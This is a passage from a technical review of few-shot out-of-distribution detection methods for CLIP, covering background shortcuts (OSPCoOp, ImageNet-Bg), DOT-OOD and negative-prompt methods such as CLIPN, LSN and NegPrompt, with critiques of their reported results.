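None of these papers compares its selected patches with object masks, which mark exactly where the object is, to show that its method selects background more accurately. Yu, Cai, Li and Sun, each with colleagues, support their claims about patches with example pictures and infer the rest from detection scores. Cai and colleagues also show failures, in which the object resembles its surroundings or has no distinctive features. Sayem and Ibrahim leave the selection unchanged and also judge their losses by detection scores.

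Detection scores are weak evidence of how well a method identifies background patches, because the methods also change the strength of the outlier term. The previous section raised this problem for FoBoR, and it also applies to SCT and Mambo, where the term's weight is at most 0.2 with 16 images per class. If LoCoOp's term is too strong, all three methods could outperform LoCoOp without identifying background any better. All three should therefore be compared with LoCoOp at a lower λ.

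It would be fairly easy to estimate roughly what share of the selected patches fall on the labelled object, because many ImageNet photographs come with boxes drawn around it. Comparing this share between images with low and high p would test SCT's starting claim. Repeating the count with Mambo's and CLIP-OS's rules would show whether either selects less of the object than LoCoOp does.

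## Familiar scenery without a known object

If the label list includes "container ship", a photograph of open water with no ship in it may pass the detector's threshold. An empty lawn may pass as "dog" in the same way. Researchers call it a shortcut when the detector accepts an image because its setting usually accompanies a known class, even though the object is absent.

Accepting an oil tanker as a container ship is a different error, because the tanker would resemble a container ship even in a dry dock. Editing the photograph can show which error has occurred. The water is responsible if the score stays high with the ship painted out, and the resemblance between the ships is responsible if it stays high with the water replaced by plain grey. Both may raise the score of a tanker at sea.

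Models like CLIP often rely on shortcuts in few-shot use. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that such models rely too heavily on a few attributes that occur with a class but aren't part of it. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi and Hasani (2025) describe the same weakness in existing OOD detectors.

LoCoOp tries to weaken these links with background patches, but its rank rule sometimes selects the object instead. Xu, Xiang and Liang (2025), in *Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed OSPCoOp, which uses separate image-editing tools to find and remove the object. Deep Paper, an unsigned online summary of the work, describes one of their examples, in which CLIP still confidently labels a picture "grey whale" after the whale is removed and only water remains.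 A confident label is weak evidence at CLIP's own low temperature. But if CLIP links water with whales before any prompt training, the training that Miyai and colleagues blame for absorbing scenery can't be the only cause of such links.

### How OSPCoOp makes and uses empty scenes

OSPCoOp prepares its outliers before training starts. For a photograph of a container ship, the steps are as follows:

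1. Grounded SAM, a segmentation model that finds objects from a text description, marks the pixels that belong to the ship. OSPCoOp enlarges this mask slightly so that no edge of the hull remains outside it.
2. LaMa, an inpainting model, fills the masked area to match its surroundings, which leaves a picture of open water.
3. CLIP compares the new picture with the original class. If the match is still strong, part of the ship may have survived, and OSPCoOp discards the picture. The usual threshold discards half of all pictures.
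4. OSPCoOp also makes texture outliers by repeating a small piece of the object across a whole image. These contain the ship's surface without its shape.

The mask has a second use during training. It divides the original photograph's patches into those that contain enough of the ship and those that don't, which replaces LoCoOp's rank rule. Xu and colleagues call this mask-guided region regularization. The total loss is

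$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{region}}+\lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}},\qquad \lambda_r=1.5,\quad \lambda_g=0.5.$$

The region loss, like LoCoOp's loss, raises the entropy of the class predictions for background patches. The image loss does the same for the constructed outliers, using their global features. Open water should therefore match all 1,000 class texts equally well, whether it is a patch of a ship photograph or the whole picture.

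The image encoder is frozen, so the masks don't change how it attends to the water, although Xu and colleagues describe them as adjusting the model's attention.

### What the outside tools add to a few labelled images

OSPCoOp is few-shot in the sense that it needs only one to sixteen labelled images per class and no hand-drawn masks. But it also uses an outline of the object in each image, which gives far more information than a class label and comes from two models that other groups trained on other data. LoCoOp, by contrast, uses only CLIP's own local features.

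Regmi (2026), in *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, objects that making outliers with large pre-trained models can take a lot of computation and careful prompting, and that it depends on what those models know. This dependence matters most for unusual images. Grounded SAM can probably find a ship, but it may fail on a rare machine part or a finding in a medical scan, where labelled images are also scarce.

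The computing requirements are modest. Masking and inpainting each need about 7.5 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 21 GB for training. With 16 images per class, training takes roughly 50% longer than LoCoOp's because there are more images to process. Scoring a test image takes no extra time.

### How much the masks contribute

Xu and colleagues compared OSPCoOp with their own runs of CoOp and LoCoOp on the standard ImageNet benchmark, using GL-MCM:

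| Images per class | CoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | LoCoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | OSPCoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.81 / 90.39 | 31.21 / 92.46 | 27.73 / 93.81 |
| 2 | 32.29 / 91.70 | 29.72 / 92.93 | 29.90 / 93.51 |
| 16 | 39.08 / 90.64 | 28.37 / 93.33 | 25.13 / 94.75 |

The CoOp figures look too weak. Other groups got an FPR95 of about 31% with 16 images, and these figures oddly show CoOp doing worse with 16 images than with two. Xu and colleagues got an FPR95 of 32.78% when they set both outlier weights to zero, which they call equivalent to CoOp. The OSPCoOp result is more dependable, because Sayem and Ibrahim got nearly the same FPR95 when they ran it.

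The 16-shot gain over LoCoOp comes mainly from the scene datasets, as one would expect of a remedy for shortcuts. FPR95 falls by seven points on both SUN and Places and by less than two on iNaturalist, but rises by almost three on Textures.

The masks themselves seem to contribute little. With 16 images per class, Xu and colleagues varied the parts of the loss:

| Version | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
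|---|---|---|
| Neither outlier loss | 32.78 | 92.05 |
| Region loss only | 28.45 | 93.94 |
| Image loss only | 25.35 | 94.14 |
| Both, with patches from the masks | 25.13 | 94.75 |
| Both, with patches from LoCoOp's rank rule | 26.41 | 94.44 |

Nearly all of the improvement in FPR95 comes from training on whole pictures of empty scenes. Replacing the rank rule with proper outlines lowers FPR95 by a further 1.3 points, but FPR95 ranged from 23.57% to 26.91% as λ_g varied between 0.25 and 2.25. Misjudged patches may therefore matter less than the criticism of LoCoOp implies, at least when the training data also include empty scenes. The texture outliers also gave no clear benefit, since FPR95 was 24.77% with inpainted scenes alone and 25.13% with both kinds.

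Other methods can also use the pictures. With one image per class, adding them lowered CoOp's FPR95 from 38.81% to 31.35%, about the same as LoCoOp without them (31.21%). Adding them to LoCoOp barely changed its result (31.08%). Xu and colleagues then added edited photographs that show a known object in front of an unrelated background but keep its label. For example, a container ship on grass is still labeled as a container ship, which discourages the model from relying on water. With both additions, LoCoOp reached 28.32% and OSPCoOp 27.77%, so OSPCoOp's own training loss gave it an advantage of about half a point.

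For these edited photographs, Xu and colleagues excluded images in which the object covers only a small part of the frame, because they reason that classifying such images inevitably relies on the background. A ship near the horizon may be a few dark pixels, and the water around it is legitimate evidence that those pixels are a ship. A detector that suppressed water completely could therefore reject some real ships.

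### ImageNet-Bg

The standard benchmark contains many scenes, but it doesn't pair them with the classes they usually accompany. Xu and colleagues built ImageNet-Bg for this purpose. They applied the masking and inpainting steps to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and obtained 48,285 pictures without the labelled object. A good detector should accept the original photograph of the ship and reject the edited one. (*ImageNet-BG*, a dataset of 434,121 images by Piekarek and Szyc (2025), is unrelated and tests how classifiers cope with changed backgrounds.)

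Some of the pictures still show part of the object, and others look unnatural. Xu and colleagues therefore applied the CLIP filter from OSPCoOp's training to create a smaller set of 24,863 pictures called ImageNet-Bg(S).

CLIP may match a picture to "container ship" because a mast is still visible or because open water alone triggers the shortcut. The filter unavoidably removes both kinds of picture, although the test should contain the second. The full set may thus penalise a detector for recognising real remnants of the object, while the filtered set leaves out many of the hardest cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting results on both sets.

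ImageNet's labels also complicate this test. They include "seashore" and "lakeside", so a picture of water may still belong to a listed class after the ship is removed. Accepting it as in-distribution would then be correct under the task's definition.

Deep Paper gives an AUROC of 90.01% for LoCoOp and 91.37% for OSPCoOp on ImageNet-Bg. Xu and colleagues state that most of the methods they tested did worse than the zero-shot CLIP methods MCM and GL-MCM. They suggest that extensive tuning can bring shortcuts back.

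This is some of the most direct evidence that training on known classes strengthens links to scenery, since the test images show the usual scenery of those classes. But another possible explanation is that training, which makes the prompts better at recognising container ships, also makes them better at recognising a leftover mast or the ship's wake. If so, the trained prompts' disadvantage should shrink on the filtered set.

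### Whether the test favours OSPCoOp

OSPCoOp trains on pictures made with the same segmentation model, inpainting model and filter as the test pictures. The source photographs differ, since those used for training come from ImageNet's training set, but LaMa, the inpainting model, may leave similar traces in both sets. A detector could therefore score well by learning to reject slightly blurred patches of water while still relying on the shortcut.

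The available figures don't suggest a large advantage of this kind. OSPCoOp leads LoCoOp by 1.36 points of AUROC on ImageNet-Bg and 1.42 points on the standard benchmark with 16 images per class. If it had mainly learned to spot inpainting, its lead would probably be larger on the inpainted test. OSPCoOp's clear gains on SUN and Places can't come from LaMa's traces in the test images, because those images are ordinary photographs.

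Firmer evidence could come from a simple control in which LaMa repaints a random area of water in photographs of ships but leaves the ships untouched. If OSPCoOp rejected many more of these photographs than LoCoOp did, it would be responding to the inpainting. Remaking ImageNet-Bg with different tools would be another good check.

### Changing the image encoder instead

OSPCoOp leaves the water in the image feature and changes how the texts match it. In *A Novel Fine-Tuned CLIP-OOD Detection Method with Double Loss Constraint* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Guo and colleagues try to reduce the water's influence on the feature itself. They use Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that most affect a model's output. In their examples, these regions extend well beyond the object. They call this "Low Focus Attention" and argue that it lets OOD images with familiar backgrounds pass as ID.

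Their method, DOT-OOD, is not prompt learning. It trains the deep layers of both CLIP encoders and the projections into the shared space. The loss adds two terms to cross-entropy, each with a weight of 0.5:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+0.5\,\bigl(1-\text{sim}(g_y,\hat f)\bigr)+0.5\,\bigl|\text{sim}(\hat f,f')\bigr|.$$

Here f̂ is a modified version of the image feature, g_y is the text embedding of the correct class, and f′ is the feature of an image from another class in the same batch. The second term pulls f̂ towards g_y, and the third pushes features of different classes apart. Neither term uses a mask or other information about the object's location. Training averages the loss over the batch.

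DOT-OOD computes f̂ by optimal transport, which moves quantities between two sets at the lowest total cost. Here the sets are the 512 numbers of the image feature and the 512 numbers of the text embedding, and the cost of pairing two numbers is 1 minus their product.

This step seems unlikely to pick out the ship. In a vector of length 1, the typical number is about 0.044, so most products are around 0.002 and nearly all the costs are close to 1. DOT-OOD also adds an entropy term that favours even pairings. As the formulas stand, each number in f̂ is therefore close to the average of all 512 image numbers, unless a few of them are unusually large. This averaging removes most of the information about the image, whether it shows a ship or water.

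With 16 images per class, the optimal transport step lowered FPR95 from 23.66% to 14.09% and raised classification accuracy from 69.39% to 74.04%. The ablation shows that the whole combination works, but not that it works by concentrating attention on the object.

The 14.09% looks far better than OSPCoOp's 25.13%, but most of the difference comes from the score. DOT-OOD uses CSP, an existing zero-shot score that compares the image with additional labels as well as the listed ones. Lu, Guo and colleagues also report other scores:

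| Score | Zero-shot CLIP: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | DOT-OOD: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.61 / 90.63 | 32.93 / 92.14 |
| GL-MCM | 35.06 / 90.90 | 32.17 / 91.36 |
| CSP | 17.51 / 95.76 | 14.09 / 96.57 |

CSP reaches 17.51% without any training. With GL-MCM, DOT-OOD is worse than LoCoOp, which has an FPR95 of 29.47% in the same paper's main comparison.

The evidence about attention consists of heat maps for selected photographs, in which the coloured area shrinks to the object after training. Lu, Guo and colleagues don't measure how much of the coloured area lies on the object across a whole dataset, and they don't test the detector on pictures with the object removed. Running DOT-OOD on ImageNet-Bg would show whether it rejects open water more often.

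Both papers also test OOD objects that resemble the ID classes, like the tanker. With ten ImageNet classes as ID and twenty similar ones as OOD, OSPCoOp has an FPR95 of 5.40%. Xu and colleagues compare this with 28.20% for LoCoOp, which they take from the SCT paper. On the same pair, Lu, Guo and colleagues report 11.20% for LoCoOp and 5.00% for zero-shot MCM, so OSPCoOp may be no better than CLIP without prompt learning. DOT-OOD reaches 3.10%, and CSP alone reaches 3.30%. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and ten others as OOD, OSPCoOp still accepts 53.80% of the OOD images.

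## Negative prompts: learning a text for what does not belong

Training on pictures of empty water helps a detector reject empty water, but does little to help it reject an oil tanker, which looks like a container ship whatever the background. Weakening the tanker's match with "container ship" could also weaken the match for real container ships. The alternative is to give the detector a negative prompt, an additional learned text that matches tankers better than "container ship" does.

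LoCoOp uses surrogate outliers to change the class texts, which Miyai and colleagues describe as pushing background away from those texts. Negative prompts instead give the outliers their own texts to match. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues divide few-shot methods by whether they have such texts. CLIP-OS adds a single text for "unknown" and Mambo adds one for background, while other methods learn a hundred or more.

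Suppose the list contains "dog" and "cat", and a photograph of a wolf has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat". At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the probability of "dog" is above 0.999. Adding a negative text with a similarity of 0.30 to the photograph would lower that probability to 0.12. A photograph of a real dog, with similarities of 0.31 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat" and 0.28 to the negative text, would still get a probability of 0.95 for "dog". The "dog" text doesn't change, so real dogs lose little probability. The difficulty is finding such a negative text without photographs of wolves.

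### Why "not a dog" does not work

CLIP handles negation badly, which is a problem for obvious negative texts such as "not a photo of a dog". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP a picture of an elephant and two texts, "not a photo of an elephant" and "not a photo of a dog". CLIP gave the first text a probability of 1.00, evidently because the word "elephant" affected the result far more than "not" did.

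In another test, the picture showed neither a dog nor a cat, and CLIP gave "a photo of a dog" a probability of 0.71 and "a photo of a cat" 0.29. Adding "not" to the cat text raised its probability to 0.66. Nie and colleagues present this as further evidence of the problem, but the changed text was true of the picture, so CLIP ranked the two texts correctly, and the elephant example is clearer evidence.

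*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared all the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 with texts for "dog" and "cat" and with negated versions of both. CLIP's similarity scores for the four texts overlapped too much to separate true descriptions from false ones.

CLIP's pre-training probably explains this. Captions mostly describe what a picture shows, so the encoders can usually match an image with its caption without using the word "not". Nie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models like CLIP treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. "Not a photo of a dog" therefore matches pictures of dogs well, so it is useless as a text for everything else.

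### CLIPN: a separate encoder for "no"

CLIPN, short for "CLIP saying no", deals with this by training a second text encoder for negated texts. The new encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder, while the two original encoders stay frozen. Wang and colleagues trained it on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. They negated each caption by putting either a phrase such as "a photo without" or 16 trainable vectors in front of it.

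For image i and caption j, CLIPN compares the ordinary text embedding g_j with the negated one, ḡ_j:

$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,\bar g_j)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,g_j)/\tau)+\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,\bar g_j)/\tau)}.$$

The main loss lowers this probability towards 0 for an image's own caption and raises it towards 1 for the captions of other images. For example, a picture of a dog should match "a photo without a cat" better than "a photo of a cat". An additional loss pushes each caption's two embeddings in opposite directions.

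At test time, CLIPN combines the class probabilities p_m from ordinary CLIP with the "no" probabilities to get a probability that the image belongs to no listed class:

$$p_{\text{unknown}}=1-\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p^{\text{no}}_m)\,p_m.$$

If CLIPN assigns an image of a wolf class probabilities of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", and "no" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the probability that the image belongs to neither class is 1 − (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.78. This exceeds both class probabilities, so CLIPN classifies the image as out-of-distribution.

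On the standard ImageNet benchmark with ViT-B/16, CLIPN had an FPR95 of 31.10% and an AUROC of 93.10%, compared with 42.74% and 90.76% for MCM. Wang and colleagues used CLIP weights trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs, but took MCM's results from its original paper. Different weights may therefore account for part of the gain.

The gain also depends on the training loss, the trained vectors and the decision rule. Without the loss that separates the two embeddings, the average AUROC over the four OOD collections is 91.01%, barely better than MCM. Replacing the trained vectors with handwritten negations gives 91.53%. A simpler decision rule that uses only the "no" probability of the best-matching class gives 86.35%, well below MCM.

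CLIPN needs only class names from the user, so it counts as zero-shot rather than few-shot. It learns the meaning of "no" from the outside captions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well it works on specialised images such as medical scans.

### ID-like: crops with prompts of their own

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take their outliers from the labelled photographs themselves. For a photograph of a dog, the method works as follows:

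1. It takes 256 random crops of the photograph.
2. CLIP compares each crop with the text "a photo of a dog".
3. The 32 best-matching crops become training images for "dog", and the 32 worst become outliers.
4. Training adjusts one prompt for each listed class, which includes the class name, and 100 outlier prompts, which consist only of trainable vectors.

The image encoder processes each crop as a separate image, so each crop has a global feature. LoCoOp's patches have only local features, while most detectors score an image at least partly by its global feature.

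Let g_m be the text embedding of class m and h_c the embedding of outlier prompt c. The score is the share of the total match that goes to the listed classes:

$$S(x)=\frac{A}{A+B},\qquad A=\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\text{sim}(f,g_m)/\tau},\qquad B=\sum_{c=1}^{100}e^{\text{sim}(f,h_c)/\tau}.$$

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(f,g_y)/\tau}}{A+B}}_{\text{ID crops}}+0.3\,\underbrace{\log S(x)}_{\text{outlier crops}}+0.2\,\underbrace{\overline{\text{sim}}(h_c,h_j)}_{\text{outlier texts}}.$$

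The first part is ordinary cross-entropy with the outlier prompts as extra wrong answers. The second lowers the score of the outliers. The third is the average similarity between pairs of outlier texts, and lowering it keeps the 100 prompts from all becoming the same.

Bai and colleagues also give a more familiar version of the second part, −log(1 − S), but found log S better for training. They explain that −log(1 − S) mainly brings outliers closer to the outlier prompts, whereas log S mainly separates them from the class prompts. The gradients suggest another difference. In both versions, the total gradient is equally strong for the two groups of prompts, but its strength is proportional to S for −log(1 − S) and to 1 − S for log S. If an outlier still looks like a listed class, with S = 0.9, the strength is 0.9 for −log(1 − S) and only 0.1 for log S.

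The chosen loss therefore has the weakest effect on the outliers that most resemble the known classes. This seems odd for a method designed around such outliers, but it may help because some of those crops probably show part of the dog.

### Near misses, scenery and pieces of the object

It makes sense to want outliers close to the known classes. An outlier just outside "dog" helps set the boundary between "dog" and "wolf", whereas another picture of a lawn adds little because CLIP can already tell lawns from dogs fairly well. Bai and colleagues hope to learn a "dog-like" text that is close to "dog" but matches wolves better than "dog" does.

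Their selection rule doesn't reliably produce near misses because it keeps the crops that match the class text least. If the dog stands on a lawn, these are mostly crops of the lawn. If the dog fills the frame, all 256 crops show the dog, and the 32 that match least may show a flank or part of a leg. Such crops are close to "dog" because they show one, and training on them as outliers can lead the detector to reject close-ups and partly hidden dogs.

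The rule takes 32 outliers from every photograph, even one with no background. It also compares crops only with the photograph's own label, so a cat in a photograph labeled "dog" can become an outlier even when "cat" is on the list.

Bai and colleagues tested their crops against outliers from other datasets:

| Outliers used in training | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of birds (CUB) | 61.83 | 86.15 |
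| Random noise | 57.15 | 85.68 |
| iNaturalist | 41.12 | 87.15 |
| SUN | 38.61 | 89.52 |
| Places | 34.88 | 91.35 |
| Textures | 28.07 | 94.07 |
| Crops, one image per class | 24.94 | 95.12 |
| Crops, four images per class | 16.38 | 96.66 |

The crops perform best even though four of the other outlier sets come from the test collections. Training on iNaturalist, for example, lowers FPR95 on iNaturalist to 1.57% but leaves it at 81.29% on Textures, so variety among the outliers seems to matter a lot. The evidence that closeness to the ID classes matters is weaker. Bai and colleagues call the four test collections "related" to the ID classes and the birds and noise "unrelated", but the related outliers also had the advantage of resembling the test images.

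### ID-like's results with and without SUN

In their main comparison on ImageNet, Bai and colleagues average over three of the four usual OOD collections and report SUN separately. The four-collection averages below add it back in:

| Images per class, collections | LoCoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | ID-like: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without SUN | 42.32 / 90.90 | 27.69 / 94.29 |
| 1, all four | 40.06 / 91.59 | 31.78 / 93.49 |
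| 4, without SUN | 38.24 / 91.60 | 26.08 / 94.36 |
| 4, all four | 36.95 / 92.01 | 30.07 / 93.68 |

Including SUN shrinks the four-shot improvement in FPR95 from 12 points to seven. The LoCoOp figures also match its results with MCM. With GL-MCM, LoCoOp's own paper reports 33.52% for one image per class, less than two points behind ID-like. (The 96.66% AUROC that Bai and colleagues claim for ImageNet-1K in their introduction appears in the outlier comparison above, not in the main results.)

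On SUN, ID-like does worse than LoCoOp, with a four-shot FPR95 of 42.03% against 33.06%. Bai and colleagues looked at 400 SUN photographs and found that 145 belonged to ImageNet classes. This is a serious fault in the benchmark, but LoCoOp was tested on the same photographs. ID-like might do worse because it is better at recognizing ImageNet objects, which might also explain FA's results on SUN. Bai and colleagues also suggest that crops help less with whole scenes because they tend to contain textures, plants and animals.

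Much of the gain comes from the score. With one image per class, MCM computed from the learned class prompts alone had an FPR95 of 49.57%, worse than zero-shot MCM on the same three collections (44.46%). Including the outlier prompts in MCM lowered the FPR95 to 44.18%, and switching to the score S lowered it to 27.69%. S adds up the matches of all listed classes, whereas MCM counts only the largest, so a photograph of a terrier can score well under S even if its probability is spread over ten similar breeds.

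The crops may help classification too. One-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 68.28%, compared with 66.88% for LoCoOp and 67.01% for zero-shot CLIP. Each photograph supplies 32 training images for its class, which may prevent some of the loss of accuracy that CoOp suffers when trained on a single image per class.

### LSN: the other classes as examples of "not"

LSN (Learn to Say No), by Nie and colleagues, uses the labelled images of all the other classes to learn what "not a cat" should match. A photograph of a dog is already an example of "not a cat" and "not a horse", so the method needs no crops or patches.

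Their motivation is that classification can succeed with too few features. Pointed ears may be enough to tell cats from horses, but a tiger has similar ears. A text for "not a cat" might respond to other features and so reveal that the tiger isn't a cat.

LSN first learns a positive prompt with CoOp or CoCoOp. For each class it then learns three negative prompts, each with its own context vectors. If ḡ_m is a negative text embedding for class m, the loss for an image of class y is

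$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}=-\log\frac{\exp(-\text{sim}(f,\bar g_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(-\text{sim}(f,\bar g_m)/\tau)}.$$

This loss is cross-entropy with the signs of the similarities reversed. It is lowest when a cat photograph matches "not a cat" much less than it matches the negative texts of the other classes. Another term, with a weight of 0.1, pushes the three negative texts of each class towards right angles to each other so that they cover different features.

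The detection score is the ordinary MCM score minus the smallest softmax probability among the negative texts. The earlier image, with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to three car models, has an MCM score of 0.358. If its similarities to the three negative texts are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25, the smallest negative probability is 0.301 and the final score is 0.057. An unlisted car with similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29 to the car models and 0.25 to each negative text scores 0.336 − 0.333, or about 0.002. Subtracting the negative probability therefore widens the gap between the two images' scores from 0.023 to 0.055.

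The smallest of M probabilities can't exceed 1/M, so with 1,000 classes the negative part of the score is at most 0.001. The negative part matters only because MCM scores at temperature 1 are also close to 0.001 with that many classes. At CLIP's usual temperature, the positive part would be far larger.

On ImageNet-1K, LSN lowered CoOp's FPR95 from 38.83% to 31.97% and CoCoOp's from 38.63% to 30.22%. LSN with CoCoOp performs about as well as CLIPN (30.22% FPR95 and 92.96% AUROC, against 31.10% and 93.10%) but uses no outside captions. Classification relies on the positive prompts alone, so accuracy doesn't change. Training and inference take about twice as long as with CoOp.

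Nie and colleagues ran their ablations with CoCoOp on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Version | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt only | 14.86 | 97.06 |
| Three positive prompts | 15.21 | 97.04 |
| Positive and negative prompts | 8.56 | 98.05 |
| The same without the right-angle term | 10.73 | 97.73 |
| Negative only, separate contexts for each class | 21.94 | 95.47 |
| The same without class names | 22.48 | 95.43 |
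| Negative only, one context for all classes | 81.27 | 82.27 |

Adding more positive prompts doesn't help, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more texts. Negative prompts hardly benefit from class names, but they need separate contexts. Nie and colleagues explain that a name such as "cat" already provides most of what a positive prompt needs, whereas the features that show something isn't a cat are too varied for one shared context.

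### NegPrompt: negative texts that stay close to the class

*Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegPrompt, which shares its negative contexts across all classes. It combines two learned contexts with every class name, giving 2,000 negative texts for ImageNet. Because the contexts are shared, they can also be used with new class names.

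Training has two stages. CoOp first learns the positive prompt from 16 images per class, and NegPrompt then freezes it. The negative contexts start as copies of the positive one, and only they change in the second stage. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}.$$

- The separation term computes a softmax over the negative texts for each ID image and pushes all of these probabilities towards equality.
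- The distance term rewards similarity between each negative text and the positive text of the same class. Without it, the negative texts could drift so far away that no image would match them.
- The diversity term lowers the similarity between the two negative texts of each class.

Li, Pang and colleagues state that the separation term moves the negative texts away from ID images. The term doesn't necessarily do this, because an ID image can satisfy it by matching the negative texts equally, even if it matches them all closely. LoCoOp's entropy loss has the same problem.

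The term is still useful because each negative text starts out identical to its positive one. At that point, a dog photograph might match the negative texts for dog, cat and car at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18. Evening these out to about 0.23 leaves the positive "dog" text at 0.30, ahead of all the negatives. The distance term opposes this change by keeping the negative "dog" text near the positive one.

At test time, NegPrompt uses MCM with all the negative texts added to the denominator:

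$$S(x)=\max_m\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f,g_m)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\text{sim}(f,g_j)/\tau)+\sum_{l=1}^{2}\sum_{j}\exp(\text{sim}(f,\bar g_{l,j})/\tau)}.$$

NegPrompt thus resembles forced prompt learning (FA), except that it freezes the class texts and trains the reference, whereas FA trains the class texts to match images better than a frozen reference does. In both, an image counts as in-distribution if it matches a class text clearly better than nearby alternatives. This comparison may also explain why shared contexts work in NegPrompt but fail in LSN's ablation. LSN's negative-only version requires "not a cat" to match cats less than it matches everything else, so one context would have to reverse the meaning of every class name. NegPrompt's negative texts only need to match the class somewhat less well than the class text does.

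Training includes no OOD images, and the finding that negative texts match them better than positive texts do comes from experiments. Li, Pang and colleagues report that images from all four standard OOD collections matched a negative text best on average, while ID images matched a positive one best.

### NegPrompt's results

With 16 images per class, NegPrompt had an average FPR95 of 23.01% and an AUROC of 94.81%, compared with 28.66% and 93.52% for LoCoOp with GL-MCM. The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 16.05% to 6.32%. On SUN, the difference was only half a point. Accuracy stayed at CoOp's 72.1%, as expected, because the positive prompt is frozen.

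Li, Pang and colleagues also claim a 28-point improvement over CoOp. They calculate this from an average of 51.68% for CoOp, but the four results printed beside it average 38.94%, so the improvement is about 16 points. They took LoCoOp's results from its original paper and used LAION-2B weights for their own method. If LoCoOp used different weights, that difference could explain part of their five-point lead over it.

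In the ablation, removing the distance term raised FPR95 to 27.06%, and removing the diversity term raised it to 26.53%. Both versions are still far better than CoOp, so most of the benefit seems to come from having negative texts and training them with the separation term. Training the positive and negative prompts together in one stage failed, with an FPR95 of 90.07% and an accuracy of 62.8%. A single negative context gave an FPR95 of 27.46%, but the reference row in that comparison repeats the results of a run trained on only a tenth of the classes, so it is unclear how much the second context helps.

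NegPrompt also did well on harder tests made by splitting ImageNet. In one, half of the hunting-dog breeds were ID and other four-legged animals were OOD, which is similar to the problem of the dog and the wolf. NegPrompt's FPR95 was 7.60%, compared with 50.76% for CoOp and 61.09% for LoCoOp. However, scoring images by the largest classifier output before the softmax gave 8.69% without negative prompts. A softmax among thirty similar breeds discards information about how well the image matches dogs in general, which this test requires. Much of NegPrompt's advantage may come from restoring that information through the negative texts in the softmax denominator.

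### Negatives from language models and collected images

Negatives can come from a language model as well as from photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build their prompts from a language model's descriptions of what distinguishes one class from another.

One method groups similar classes, such as tiger, wolf, bear, leopard and lion, and asks a language model which visible features set each one apart. If the answer for the tiger is "striped fur", the positive prompt is "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur". The other animals get negative prompts such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur".

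These negatives mean something different from LSN's. "A wolf without striped fur" correctly describes a wolf, which is a listed class, so photographs of wolves should match it. The prompt marks the boundary between two known classes and doesn't directly describe anything unlisted. Because CLIP handles negation so poorly, He and colleagues train one matrix to transform the text embeddings and another to transform the image features. The losses align each negative prompt with images of its own class and separate it from its counterpart.

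A graph neural network then links each training image's patches to the most similar prompts and passes information between them. At test time, the network processes only the image patches, and the detector computes an energy score from the network's output.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and descriptions from GPT-4o, the average AUROC over four OOD collections was 93.80%, compared with 90.55% for NegPrompt. Descriptions from four other language models gave averages between 92.06% and 92.73%. On CIFAR-10, the OOD collection most similar to CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 49.75%, compared with 49.96% for NegPrompt. This result is disappointing because descriptions of class boundaries should have helped most on that collection.

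When He and colleagues removed the negative and positive prompts in turn, the negative ones proved more useful. But without the graph network, the method was slightly worse than zero-shot CLIPN, so most of the improvement depends on training this additional network.

LAPT (Label-driven Automated Prompt Tuning), which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues presented in 2024, automates the collection of images instead. According to the survey by Miyai and colleagues, it generates or retrieves images for the ID classes, then tunes prompts with separate learned tokens for ID and OOD classes. *ANTS* (2025) shapes the negative texts at test time, with help from a language model that also accepts images.

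ID-like, LSN and NegPrompt are few-shot in the ordinary sense, because the only images they use are a few labelled ones per class. Miyai and colleagues also count LAPT as few-shot because it trains on ID images, even though the user doesn't have to supply them. LAPT doesn't fit well in a comparison at a fixed number of shots, because it can collect far more than sixteen images per class. The paper by He and colleagues examines how the number of training images affects the prompts, but it doesn't present its main results as few-shot, and its method also draws on a language model's knowledge of every class.

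## Separate prompts for image regions

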